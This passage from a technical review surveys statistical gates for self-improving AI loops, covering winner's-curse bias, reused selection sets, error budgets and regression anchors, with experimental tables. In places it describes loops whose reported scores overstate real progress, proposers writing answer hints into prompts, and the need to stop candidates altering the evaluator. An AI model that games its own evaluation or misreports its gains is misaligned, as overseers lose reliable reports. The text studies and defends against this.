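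### What the PACE experiments found

The experiments used three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their weights stayed fixed while a separate language model proposed changes to their prompts. The main task was grade-school arithmetic. Each run used 40 questions for selection and another 120 for an audit. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the audit questions did not rise.

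In one set of runs, ZayxShawn planted an improvement by giving the agent a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. The other set had no planted improvement, and the agent sampled its answers at random, which made the selection scores noisy. The first set had five random seeds per model, and the second had three.

| Setting | Model | Keep-if-better: accepted per run | Of these, false | Accuracy change (points) | PACE: accepted per run | Accuracy change (points) |
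|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Planted gain | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| No planted gain | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No planted gain | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| No planted gain | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

When a real improvement was planted, PACE accepted it in every run and accepted nothing else. At 3B, PACE had a 20-point advantage over keep-if-better, but keep-if-better's results varied by 30 points from seed to seed, and ZayxShawn considers the gap to be within that noise. At 1.5B, the false acceptances did not lower the final score.

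When no gain was planted, keep-if-better kept changing the prompt for no reason, and the smallest model got worse. Similar runs on a second arithmetic test and on multiple-choice science questions showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that keep-if-better accepts changes because of noise when the test set is small. It is much weaker evidence that PACE is a good gate, because a gate that rejected everything would have done just as well in these runs.

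The planted improvement was also very easy to detect. A gain of 57 points means a lead of about 23 on 40 questions, and an ordinary fixed-length paired test did exactly as well as PACE. To be accepted, a candidate needs a lead of at least eight questions, a fifth of the selection set, when the gate stops. When ZayxShawn reduced the planted gain to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them on average, while keep-if-better captured all 18 but had 17% false acceptances. Nobody tested a true gain of two or three points, the size that would mostly occur in a mature pipeline. On 40 questions, PACE would almost always reject a gain that small.

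PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than keep-if-better. A rule that also stopped evaluating candidates once they could no longer reach 20 would use even fewer.

### Confirming on reserved tasks

Sometimes the proposer needs to run many tests of its own before it has a candidate worth submitting. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let the proposer test freely, then required one more test on tasks it had never been able to use.

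The agent is a 27-billion-parameter language model that carries out household tasks in a text simulation, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Between stretches of work, it has sessions the researchers call nights, when it reads the record of its attempts and may edit its own weights directly, without training. It can run the edited and unedited versions on the same practice tasks with the same random seeds. The software reports each difference with its standard error and labels any difference within two standard errors of zero as noise.

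That threshold isn't enough on its own. The agent ran 63 paired tests over four nights. Even if none of its edits had any effect, one or two would still have looked clearly favourable on any given measure. So the researchers reserved 300 practice tasks that the agent could not request. When the agent proposed keeping an edit, it got a single comparison on 256 of them.

The agent kept one edit in four nights, on the second night. On the first and third nights it found nothing worth confirming and withdrew its edits. On the fourth, its own practice tests showed more completed tasks, but the gain never exceeded two standard errors. The reserved tasks showed no gain, so the agent withdrew that edit too. A gate that relied on the practice tests and ignored the noise would have accepted the edit.

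The edit from the second night targeted a specific fault. The agent wasted about a third of its steps by reasoning until it reached the length limit without choosing an action. In the confirmation, the edit cut the share of wasted steps by 6.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. The completion rate rose by 3.9 points, with a standard error of 2.1, which is within the noise. The instructions were to keep an edit if it clearly reduced the fault and did not clearly lower the completion rate.

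Choosing the less noisy measure made a decision possible with 256 tasks. But a precise measure can improve while performance gets worse, as Braun found with training loss. Fan and colleagues partly guarded against this by also checking completions, and a much larger test later supported the decision. On separate held-out tasks, with 48 new seeds for each, the edited agent completed 45.2% and the original 41.6%. The 95% interval for the gain was 1.9 to 5.2 points.

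In this system, the agent makes the final decision after seeing the confirmation result. The software runs the comparison and protects the reserved tasks, but the rule for keeping an edit is an instruction in the agent's prompt. The 27B agent followed it both times. A 9B model from the same family edited two parts of its network and never requested a test. The software ran the confirmation when the model's session ended, the edit failed, and the model withdrew it.

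## Errors that build up over many decisions

ZayxShawn's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so false acceptances add up over a run that tests hundreds. If each of 100 candidates equal to the current model has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that the gate rejects them all is 0.6%.

Errors add up in this way even if every test uses new questions. Most systems reuse one selection set for the whole run because questions with reliable answers are expensive, and this reuse also makes the score a poor guide to ability. Each accepted candidate passed partly because it happened to suit those particular questions, and the next candidate builds on it. A proposer that sees which questions the incumbent got wrong can also write hints for them into the prompt. After enough rounds, the score may be much higher with little improvement on other questions.

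### The winner's curse

Choosing among several candidates inflates the winner's score even in a single round, an effect called the *winner's curse*. A measured gain is the true gain plus an error, and the candidate with the highest measured gain probably had an error in its favor.

Suppose a proposer writes $K$ candidates whose true gains have a standard deviation of $s$, and the test adds an independent error with a standard deviation of $e$ to each. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. If everything follows a normal distribution, the best measured gain exceeds the average by $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, where $\kappa_K$ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. On average, only a fraction

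$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

of that lead is real.

With $s = 2$ points and $e = 4$ points, the highest-scoring of four candidates appears 4.6 points better than the average candidate but is really 0.9 points better. The highest-scoring of 16 appears 7.9 points better but is really 1.6 points better. A wider search finds better candidates, but it increases the measured gain more than the real one.

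Keep-if-better adds to the bias when most proposals are harmful, because a harmful proposal passes only when test error makes it look like an improvement. A candidate that is truly 4 points worse than the incumbent, tested with the same error of 4 points, passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain averages about 2 points, so the score overstates its effect by about 6 points.

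### Loops that overstate their progress

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this bias in loops where small Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model sees four questions it got wrong and writes four new instructions. The keep-if-better rule installs the highest-scoring one if it beats the current one. A run lasts 20 rounds, so the loop scores up to 80 candidates on the same selection set. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K).

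After some exploratory runs, they wrote down their hypotheses and design before starting a larger study of 336 runs. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight random seeds for each rule and selection-set size, and measured true progress on 600 held-out questions. The failures shown to the proposer came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the evaluation. These are the results for keep-if-better, in percentage points:

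| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Same, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the score rose by 12.5 points in the 16-item loops while held-out accuracy fell slightly. The larger set reduced the gap significantly in three of the four settings, and the reduction on Banking77 was just short of significance ($p = 0.058$). The larger set also led to much better instructions on TREC, but not on the other two tasks.

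One reason for the large bias is that good proposals were rare. In the exploratory runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4–39% of later rewrites improved on their incumbent. Among four candidates scored on 16 items, the top scorer's real lead over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

An inflated score also makes the incumbent harder to replace, because a new candidate has to beat that lucky score on the same questions. Keep-if-better may therefore become stricter without anyone changing the rule, a possible effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. In one setting, they removed it by drawing a new selection set of 64 questions every round. Over three seeds, the loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and the final held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three seeds are weak evidence, but the result makes sense because,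 when most proposals are harmful, new questions give each round's bad candidates another chance to score well by luck.

The same bias appears in two published prompt optimizers. GEPA asks a language model to study failures and revise the instruction, then returns the version with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions at the start and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with newer Qwen models and five seeds, giving GEPA a budget of 1,000 scored answers:

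| Optimizer and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The optimizers use these scores for selection. The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so the table doesn't cast doubt on its published gains.

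A larger validation set didn't help GEPA find better prompts, probably because it left less of the budget for searching. With 16 validation items, GEPA made about ten times as many revisions as with 256. For MIPROv2, which chose among practically the same instructions in both cases, the larger set doubled the real gain on TREC.

A small audit can correct the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a 16-item loop uses on its candidates. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so one audit of this size often can't show whether a particular run improved. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

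### Revealing less about the test

Two methods from 2015 address the reuse of test data by limiting what each test reveals. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, where entrants can tune their submissions to the leaderboard. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so entrants learn nothing from small lucky gains. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. It returns the training result if the two roughly agree, and otherwise returns the held-out result with some noise added.

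A gate can reveal even less by releasing only a single bit per decision, accept or reject. Hamm and Zhang analyse this design with a *certification set* that only the gate uses. The proposer gets its examples of failures from other questions.

Their proof counts the ways in which the certification set could have influenced the run. Suppose the gate makes $T$ decisions and accepts at most $k$ candidates before someone replaces the set. Apart from the proposer's own random choices, the pattern of acceptances determines every candidate, and there are at most $(T+1)^k$ such patterns. The estimates only have to be accurate for all of those patterns at once. For a gate that compares two versions on $n$ items of a single kind, every measured gain is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

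$$\nu = \sqrt{\frac{2\left(k\ln(T+1) + \ln(4T/\delta)\right)}{n}}$$

of the true gain.

For example, with 300 decisions, at most five acceptances and $\delta = 5\%$, keeping every measured gain within five points of the truth requires about 31,000 items for the whole run. Drawing fresh items for each decision would require about 7,500 each time, or more than two million in total. Doubling the number of decisions raises the 31,000 only to about 34,000, while allowing ten acceptances raises it to about 54,000. Hamm and Zhang describe these bounds as loose, but even a much smaller requirement could exceed the few hundred questions that many pipelines have.

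Hiding the test questions from the proposer only partly prevents overstated gains. In one experiment, the keep-if-better rule made 100 decisions using 60 questions. When the proposer's examples of failures came from those same questions, the final score overstated the gain by 6.8 points. When they came from elsewhere, it still overstated the gain by 4.6 points, because the rule was choosing among many prompts using a small set of questions. With 240 questions, the overstatement was about one point either way.

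### An error budget for the whole run

A certification set keeps measured gains close to the true gains. A gate can also limit the chance of even one false acceptance during the run by making its test stricter as attempts accumulate.

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), the gate that Wu and colleagues propose, starts with an error budget $\delta$, such as 5%. The $k$th attempt gets a share $\alpha_k$, and the shares can add up to no more than $\delta$. One choice is

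$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

which works because $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac1{12} + \dots = 1$. The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the 40th about 0.003%.

Let $H_k$ be the event that candidate $k$ is no better than its incumbent, and $A_k$ the event that the gate accepts it. The theorem states that if the chance of $A_k$, given everything that happened before the test, is at most $\alpha_k$ whenever $H_k$ is true, then

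$$P\Big(\bigcup_{k\ge1}(H_k\cap A_k)\Big) \;\le\; \delta.$$

The proof adds up the chances of error, since the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This holds even if the attempts aren't independent, which matters because each candidate depends on earlier decisions.

The assumptions are more demanding than the proof:

- The tester must fix the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and $\alpha_k$ before seeing any results.
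- The test items must be a new random sample. They may come from the same large pool each time, but then the guarantee covers only accuracy on that pool.
- Every attempt must use up its share of the budget, including failed and interrupted ones. Otherwise the system could keep retrying until it got lucky.
- No candidate may change the evaluator or the record of the budget.

If the score also keeps the same meaning and the system installs exactly what it tested, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the incumbent's true score never falls. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gate will ever accept a successor.

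Wu and colleagues ran the procedure twice in a row on an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 on a fresh sample of 25,000, so the gate accepted it. The second gained 0.43 points on the development images, but on fresh images it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. An ordinary 5% test would have made the same two decisions, so this run shows that the procedure works but not that the budget helps.

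### How many items the budget requires

Wu and colleagues also give a bound on the amount of testing. A fixed-length version of the test will accept a candidate whose true gain is $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

For a one-point gain, $\mu = 0.01$. With 80% power, $\beta = 0.2$. If the first test could use the whole 5% budget, the bound would be

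$$\frac{2}{0.0001}\,(1.73+1.27)^2 \approx 180{,}000$$

paired items. The 40th attempt gets $0.05/(40\times41) \approx 0.00003$, which raises the first term in the brackets to 3.22 and the requirement to about 400,000. The allowance has shrunk by a factor of 1,640, but the number of items has only a little more than doubled. The size of the gain matters much more: a five-point gain would need only a twenty-fifth as many items in either case.

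These worst-case figures are enough for this test whatever the scores are, but a better test may need far fewer items. If the two versions disagree on a tenth of the questions, an ordinary paired test needs about 6,200 items at the 5% level and about 23,500 at the level used for the 40th attempt.

Even so, a strict budget makes the gate miss improvements. Wu and colleagues simulated runs of 40 rounds in which they knew every candidate's true effect, and compared SGM with a gate that used the full 5% for each test. Across four settings, SGM made at least one false acceptance in 0.15–0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35–3.95% for the other gate. But SGM finished with a lower true score in all four. When the strongest available improvements were small, SGM accepted about 0.3 real improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for the other gate.

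In this simulation, nearly all of the extra errors that SGM's budget prevented were changes with no effect. At most one run in 2,000 under the 5% gate included a harmful change.

Because the allowance shrinks, a pipeline that can use only a fixed number of win-or-loss comparisons per attempt will eventually stop accepting successors, even if the proposer keeps finding improvements. Collecting more evidence for later attempts can avoid this, while resetting the budget gives up the original guarantee.

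*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds SGM's rule into a larger coding agent called SEA. SEA keeps its language model frozen and adjusts only the scaffold and a small set of steering instructions. Each change needs a recorded test result that counts against a fixed error budget. Changing an agent also changes the data it generates and then learns from, and SEA corrects for this. Sengupta leaves open whether the original guarantees still hold under this feedback.

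With SEA's added methods, one strong base model solved four more of 52 software repair tasks and another solved five more. These results come from single runs. Sengupta left out the gate for scaffold edits because it took too long, so the results don't show whether that gate works.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

By SGM's standard, a run that accepts 20 real improvements and one bad update has failed, though many developers would be happy with it. Gao and colleagues instead limit the expected share of accepted updates that are worse than the incumbent by at least a set tolerance.

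The TRUST gate also uses up a budget over the run, but the same amount of budget allows a more lenient test after each acceptance, because one more mistake would be a smaller share of the total. After nine acceptances, the test can be ten times as lenient as at the start. A language model sets how much of the budget to use on each candidate. The guarantee holds even if poor choices waste the budget.

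TRUST reuses its validation questions, so it requires more evidence when a question has appeared before. The theorem holds only if this correction is at least as large as the bias from reuse, and Gao and colleagues cannot determine the right size from the data. In one setting with five seeds, an average of 10% of accepted updates were not improvements, and removing the correction raised this to 23%.

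The main experiments used a limit of 30% and a tolerance of ten points. The formal guarantee was therefore weak, ensuring only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates would lose ten points or more. In practice, only 2.78% of accepted updates failed to improve the held-out score, compared with nearly half under keep-if-better. The guarantee explains little of this difference, since it would have allowed far worse results.

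### Capping the model's capacity

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, take a different approach. They limit the set of models that the system can ever choose from. Their *two-gate rule* accepts a candidate only if it passes both of these checks:

1. Its error on the validation set is lower than the incumbent's by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ covers the estimation error and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth having.
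2. It belongs to a family of models, fixed in advance, whose capacity is no more than $K$.

Capacity here means VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost any answers on a small test, so one of its models may score well by luck. Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that keeps adding higher powers to a polynomial. Each added power may improve the fit to the available data, but without a limit the learner eventually has so many possible models that no fixed amount of data can reliably show which are good.

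The cap makes it safe to reuse the validation set. The estimation error, which is of the order of

$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

applies to every model in the family at once, so it doesn't matter how the system chose among them or how many candidates it tried. With high probability, each accepted change reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. But the designer has to fix the family and the thresholds before looking at the validation data, and the system must not be able to loosen either check.

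In practice, meeting the cap takes a lot of data. A frozen language model with prompts of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{470}$ possible prompts. By the standard bound, guaranteeing that every prompt's measured score is within five points of its true score takes about 217,000 questions, and the candidate would then have to lead by more than ten points. The requirement would usually be far higher for a system that edits the weights of a large network. The rule explains why a validation gain is weaker evidence when the system can also enlarge its own model, but current language-model loops could rarely test on enough questions to get the guarantee.

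### Fewer errors without a better final score

Hu and Tang's results on whether this testing produces a better system are discouraging. They compared keep-if-better with three stricter rules over complete runs. One was the McNemar test at the 5% level. Another, select-then-confirm, chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.

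The third used a pilot run to estimate how good proposals usually are, and discounted each measured gain accordingly. If the average proposal loses 3 points, true effects have a standard deviation of 2, and independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of 4, the gate should accept a candidate only when its measured lead is at least 12 points. By the same reasoning, keep-if-better is the best rule for a single decision only when the average proposal neither helps nor hurts.

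With 16 questions, the results over 32 runs per rule were:

| Rule | Changes accepted | Of these, harmful | Final held-out gain compared with keep-if-better (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 69 | 19 | – |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | −1.6 |
| Pilot-calibrated | 50 | 15 | −2.1 |
| McNemar, 5% | 3 | 0 | −5.1 |

All three rules accepted fewer harmful changes, but none finished ahead. With 64 questions, they again finished lower on average, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. At 16 questions, the differences for select-then-confirm and the pilot-calibrated rule are within the noise, and the study could easily have missed an advantage of one or two points. The McNemar rule lost ground mostly on TREC, where it rejected early rewrites that would have helped a great deal.

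The pilot-calibrated rule did better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions, by 0.77 points per decision with 16 items, but that advantage didn't carry over to whole runs. Lock-in is a plausible reason, since it may make keep-if-better stricter after the first few rounds anyway.

The studies that favour stricter gates mostly counted false acceptances rather than measuring final performance. ZayxShawn's experiments with PACE counted them in runs that had either one very large planted improvement or none. Wu and colleagues also counted them, but in their simulation the stricter budget lowered the final score.

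Gao and colleagues' comparison is the closest to Hu and Tang's because it reports held-out scores after 30 rounds. It used 200 validation questions, three benchmarks, two models and five seeds. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average, keep-if-better 23.6 and PACE 22.4. TRUST's lead over keep-if-better was 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 if the runs are independent, and keep-if-better finished ahead of TRUST in two of the six settings. One version of SGM never accepted an update, and another accepted three in total. With 200 questions, SGM's fixed-length test would require a measured lead of about 19 points at the first attempt and 31 points by the 30th.

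There is good evidence that stricter rules reduce false acceptances, but little evidence that they produce a better final system. On TREC, Hu and Tang got a much larger benefit by keeping the simple rule and increasing the selection set from 16 to 256 questions.

TRUST's clearest advantage was during the run. At some point, the held-out score fell below an earlier level by an average of 5.0 points under keep-if-better and 0.05 points under TRUST. Such a fall matters if people are using every version along the way, though a developer who releases only the final version may not care about it.

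## Checking that old abilities survive

The gates described so far mostly depend on a candidate's average score. Even when measured perfectly, the average can't show whether the candidate has lost an ability the incumbent had. A candidate that solves ten new problems but fails eight that the incumbent solved has the higher score, yet anyone who relied on those eight will find it worse.

### Catastrophic forgetting

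Neural networks are prone to such losses because the same weights serve many tasks. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the new examples, and it doesn't protect the old tasks unless someone adds a term for them to the training objective. Researchers call the resulting damage *catastrophic forgetting*. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one and then on sums that add two, and it forgot the first set while learning the second.

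Some methods from continual learning, the study of training a model on one task after another, penalize changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. Others use replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested a form of replay in which the model writes its own practice questions and answers before the update. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model to judge the stance of Chinese texts. Ordinary training lowered its average accuracy on four other benchmarks by 4.3 points, while training with replay raised it by 1.1 points, even though the practice questions came from benchmarks other than those four. The gain on the new task was about 28 points either way.

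When the number of training examples is fixed, replay leaves fewer for the new task. Cho and colleagues used 59 of 256 examples for replay, which reduced the worst loss on an old benchmark from 1.6 to 0.7 points but also cut the gain on the new task, medical exam questions, from 1.2 to 0.5 points. A better learning rate can both improve learning of the new task and preserve old abilities. Of five rates they tried on a smaller model, the lowest gave the largest gain on the new task and kept 97% of previously correct answers, while the highest lowered accuracy on the new task and kept only 33%.

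Forgetting is usually milder in commercial-style training than in continual-learning experiments. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after further training in almost 30 cases and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, often alongside large gains in mathematics. But a self-improving loop may train hundreds of times, and SEAL, a language model that learns from notes it writes itself, forgets earlier facts as it learns later ones.

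### Negative flips

Old abilities can also disappear when the new model doesn't start from the old weights. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call an item a *negative flip* if the old classifier gets it right and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse, and the change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative ones.

Two versions of the same image classifier, trained from different random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one version with the other would leave accuracy unchanged but introduce errors on 5.2% of all images. These new errors, on images the old model classified correctly, are called negative flips. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with this classifier caused negative flips on about 3% of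 images. Adding a training term that pulls the new model towards the old one's outputs, especially where the old one was right, cut negative flips between two versions of a smaller network from 6.4% to 2.4%, while raising the error rate by only 0.2 points.

In language models, an almost unchanged average can hide similar losses. Cho and colleagues found that after a short round of training on medical questions, 3.56% of answers on four other benchmarks had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so the average rose by 0.05 points.

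Some of these flips happen by chance. Suppose a model reliably answers 73% of a set of four-option questions correctly and guesses the rest, and so scores about 80%. On a second try its guesses come out differently, and about 5% of all answers go from right to wrong even though the model has lost no ability. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these chance flips. A more direct solution is to ask each question many times.

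Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three successive OpenAI models by asking 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test adjusted for the number of questions.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
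|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When Xu and Wu shuffled the model labels 1,000 times, the procedure almost never found a reliable change, so noise can't explain these figures. The shares would be lower on easier tests, since they deliberately chose benchmarks with many questions that the models answered inconsistently. A lower score can also reflect formatting rather than lost knowledge. The 3.9-point fall in following instructions almost disappears under a looser scoring rule that ignores small differences in format, though a program that reads the model's output may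 still fail on the wrong format.

Updates can also break a gate's evaluator if it is a language model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used successive models to grade search results with the same prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the results that 3.1 had graded correctly.

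*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single measure, such as the new model's confidence, predicts which items an update will break across tasks. A gate therefore has to run the old items again, although a reliable predictor would save a lot of that testing.

### Limiting what one edit may break

A paired comparison already contains the information needed to check for regressions, because its losses are the items that the incumbent solved and the candidate failed. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured these regressions in agents that edit a *skill document*, a text that sets out their workflow and tool use. With DeepSeek-V4 under keep-if-better, accepted edits caused failures on 2.5% to 42.8% of the items that the incumbent had solved, depending on the benchmark. Across all four models tested, the range was 2.4%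 to 45.6%.

Their gate, SAGE, counts $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses and accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

1. The weighted gain $w - \lambda\ell$ is positive, where $\lambda \ge 1$ sets how many wins it takes to make up for one loss.
2. The wins are statistically reliable. If $\lambda = 1$, this is the McNemar test. For larger values, the gate tests whether the candidate truly wins more than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the disagreements, rather than more than half.
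3. The losses are no more than a set share of the items that the incumbent solves.

For example, a candidate with twelve wins and two losses passes a 5% test when $\lambda = 1$ ($p \approx 0.006$). When $\lambda = 2$, the candidate must show that it wins more than two thirds of disagreements, and the same record fails ($p \approx 0.11$). Eight wins and no losses would still pass at $\lambda = 2$ ($p \approx 0.04$).

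SAGE reduced the regression rate in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, often to zero, and left it unchanged in the other. Its final score was also higher in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. The version without the statistical test gained 6.2 points. Counting wins and losses equally would be the same as keep-if-better, so those 6.2 points must come from the extra weight on losses or from the cap.

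These results favour strict gates much more than those of Hu and Tang, who found no improvement in final scores, possibly because the edits here did far more damage and there was more to gain by blocking them. But Wang and colleagues report no error bars, no value for $\lambda$ and no count of accepted edits, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The gate also reuses its validation questions throughout the run.

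Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, also cap losses on solved tasks, but they do so to guarantee that the overall average rises. Suppose the current agent fails 40% of its tasks, and the rule lets scores on the 60% it solves change by up to 5 points on average. In the worst case, this lowers the overall average by 3 points. Gains on the tasks the agent used to fail must therefore raise the overall average by more than 3 points, plus an allowance for measurement error.

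This rule becomes impractical as the agent improves. When the agent fails only 5% of the time, the same allowance could lead to a loss of 4.75 points, while fixing every failure would gain only 5. Cai and colleagues therefore give a second rule that subtracts the candidate's measured losses instead of the largest permitted ones. They tested 288 changes to an agent on programming tasks. On repeated evaluation, roughly 26% to 39% of the changes appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had generated them, though these shares are very uncertain. Only two of the 288 passed validation, which used 48 tasks for each decision.

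### Losses that add up

SAGE and the rules of Cai and colleagues compare each candidate with the current version. If each accepted edit is allowed a small loss, these losses can add up to a large one over a long run.

Consider a system with two kinds of task, geometry and arithmetic. The gate requires the average to rise by at least half a point and lets neither category fall by more than 5 points. Each edit costs 5 points in geometry and gains 6 in arithmetic:

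| Accepted edits | Geometry | Arithmetic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 75 | 26 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 70 | 32 | 51 |
| 10 | 30 | 80 | 55 |

Suppose a gate allows each candidate to score up to 5 points below the previous version in geometry. The starting version scores 80, and each edit lowers the score by 5. Every edit passes, and after ten of them geometry has lost 50 points. If the gate instead compares each candidate with the starting version, it accepts the first edit and rejects the second, so geometry never falls below 75. Approved medical models can decline in the same gradual way if a regulator compares each version only with the previous one.

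Hamm and Zhang analyse this problem with their TAME rule. It accepts a candidate $h'$ in place of the incumbent $h$ if

$$\hat u(h') - \hat u(h) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \hat s_c(h') \ge a_c - \eta \ \text{ for every category } c.$$

Here $\hat u$ is the measured average, $\hat s_c$ the measured score on category $c$, $\tau$ the margin and $\eta$ the tolerance. The anchor $a_c$ can be any of these:

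- **The incumbent's score.** It falls whenever the gate accepts a loss, so the next candidate may lose the same amount again.
- **The starting score.** It never changes, so it limits the total loss, but a category that has improved may fall all the way back.
- **The best score so far.** It rises with each new record and never falls. If geometry has reached 90, no later version may measure below 85.

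If measurements are exact, a fixed or rising anchor limits the loss in each category to the tolerance $\eta$. If they are noisy, the limit is $\eta + 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any measured category score. Suppose the tolerance is 2 points and scores can be wrong by 5. A category with a true score of 80 might measure 75 at the start, and a candidate with a true score of 68 might measure 73. The gate would accept the candidate, even though the category's true score has dropped by 12 points. Later acceptances cannot push the loss beyond 12 points, because the anchor never falls below 75.

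Guarantees against a fixed level predate self-improving language models. In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced high-confidence policy improvement, which replaces a policy (a rule for choosing actions) only when a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance exceeds a required level. Later methods apply such a test to each of several objectives. These methods certify the single policy they return, whereas Hamm and Zhang bound the loss in every category for every version the loop deploys.

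### What the anchors prevent and what they cost

Hamm and Zhang compared the anchors in three simulated problems: a system assembled from separate skills, a system tuned in small steps, and a prompt made of rules. Each had six categories and 300 decisions per run. The gates used 100 new items per category, a tolerance of 5 points and a margin of two standard errors, while keep-if-better reused a fixed set. The figures below come from the hardest setting, where changes that help one category often hurt others.

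They also ran the gates on a real loop, in which the small language model Qwen3-4B rewrote a prompt shared by six categories of arithmetic and geometry problems. Each run had 50 decisions. A category counted as lost if its score fell more than 20 points below its starting score at any time during the run.

| Gate | Simulated runs that lost a category | Simulated gain (points) | Prompt runs that lost a category | Prompt gain (points) |
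|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 40–98% | 19–44 | 7 of 15 | 44 |
| Margin on the average only | 25–82% | 10–35 | 6 of 15 | 40 |
| Margin, incumbent anchor | 20–58% | 8–35 | 0 of 15 | 34 |
| Margin, starting anchor | 1% or less | 2–31 | 0 of 15 | 37 |
| Margin, best-so-far anchor | under 1% | 2–23 | 0 of 15 | 34 |

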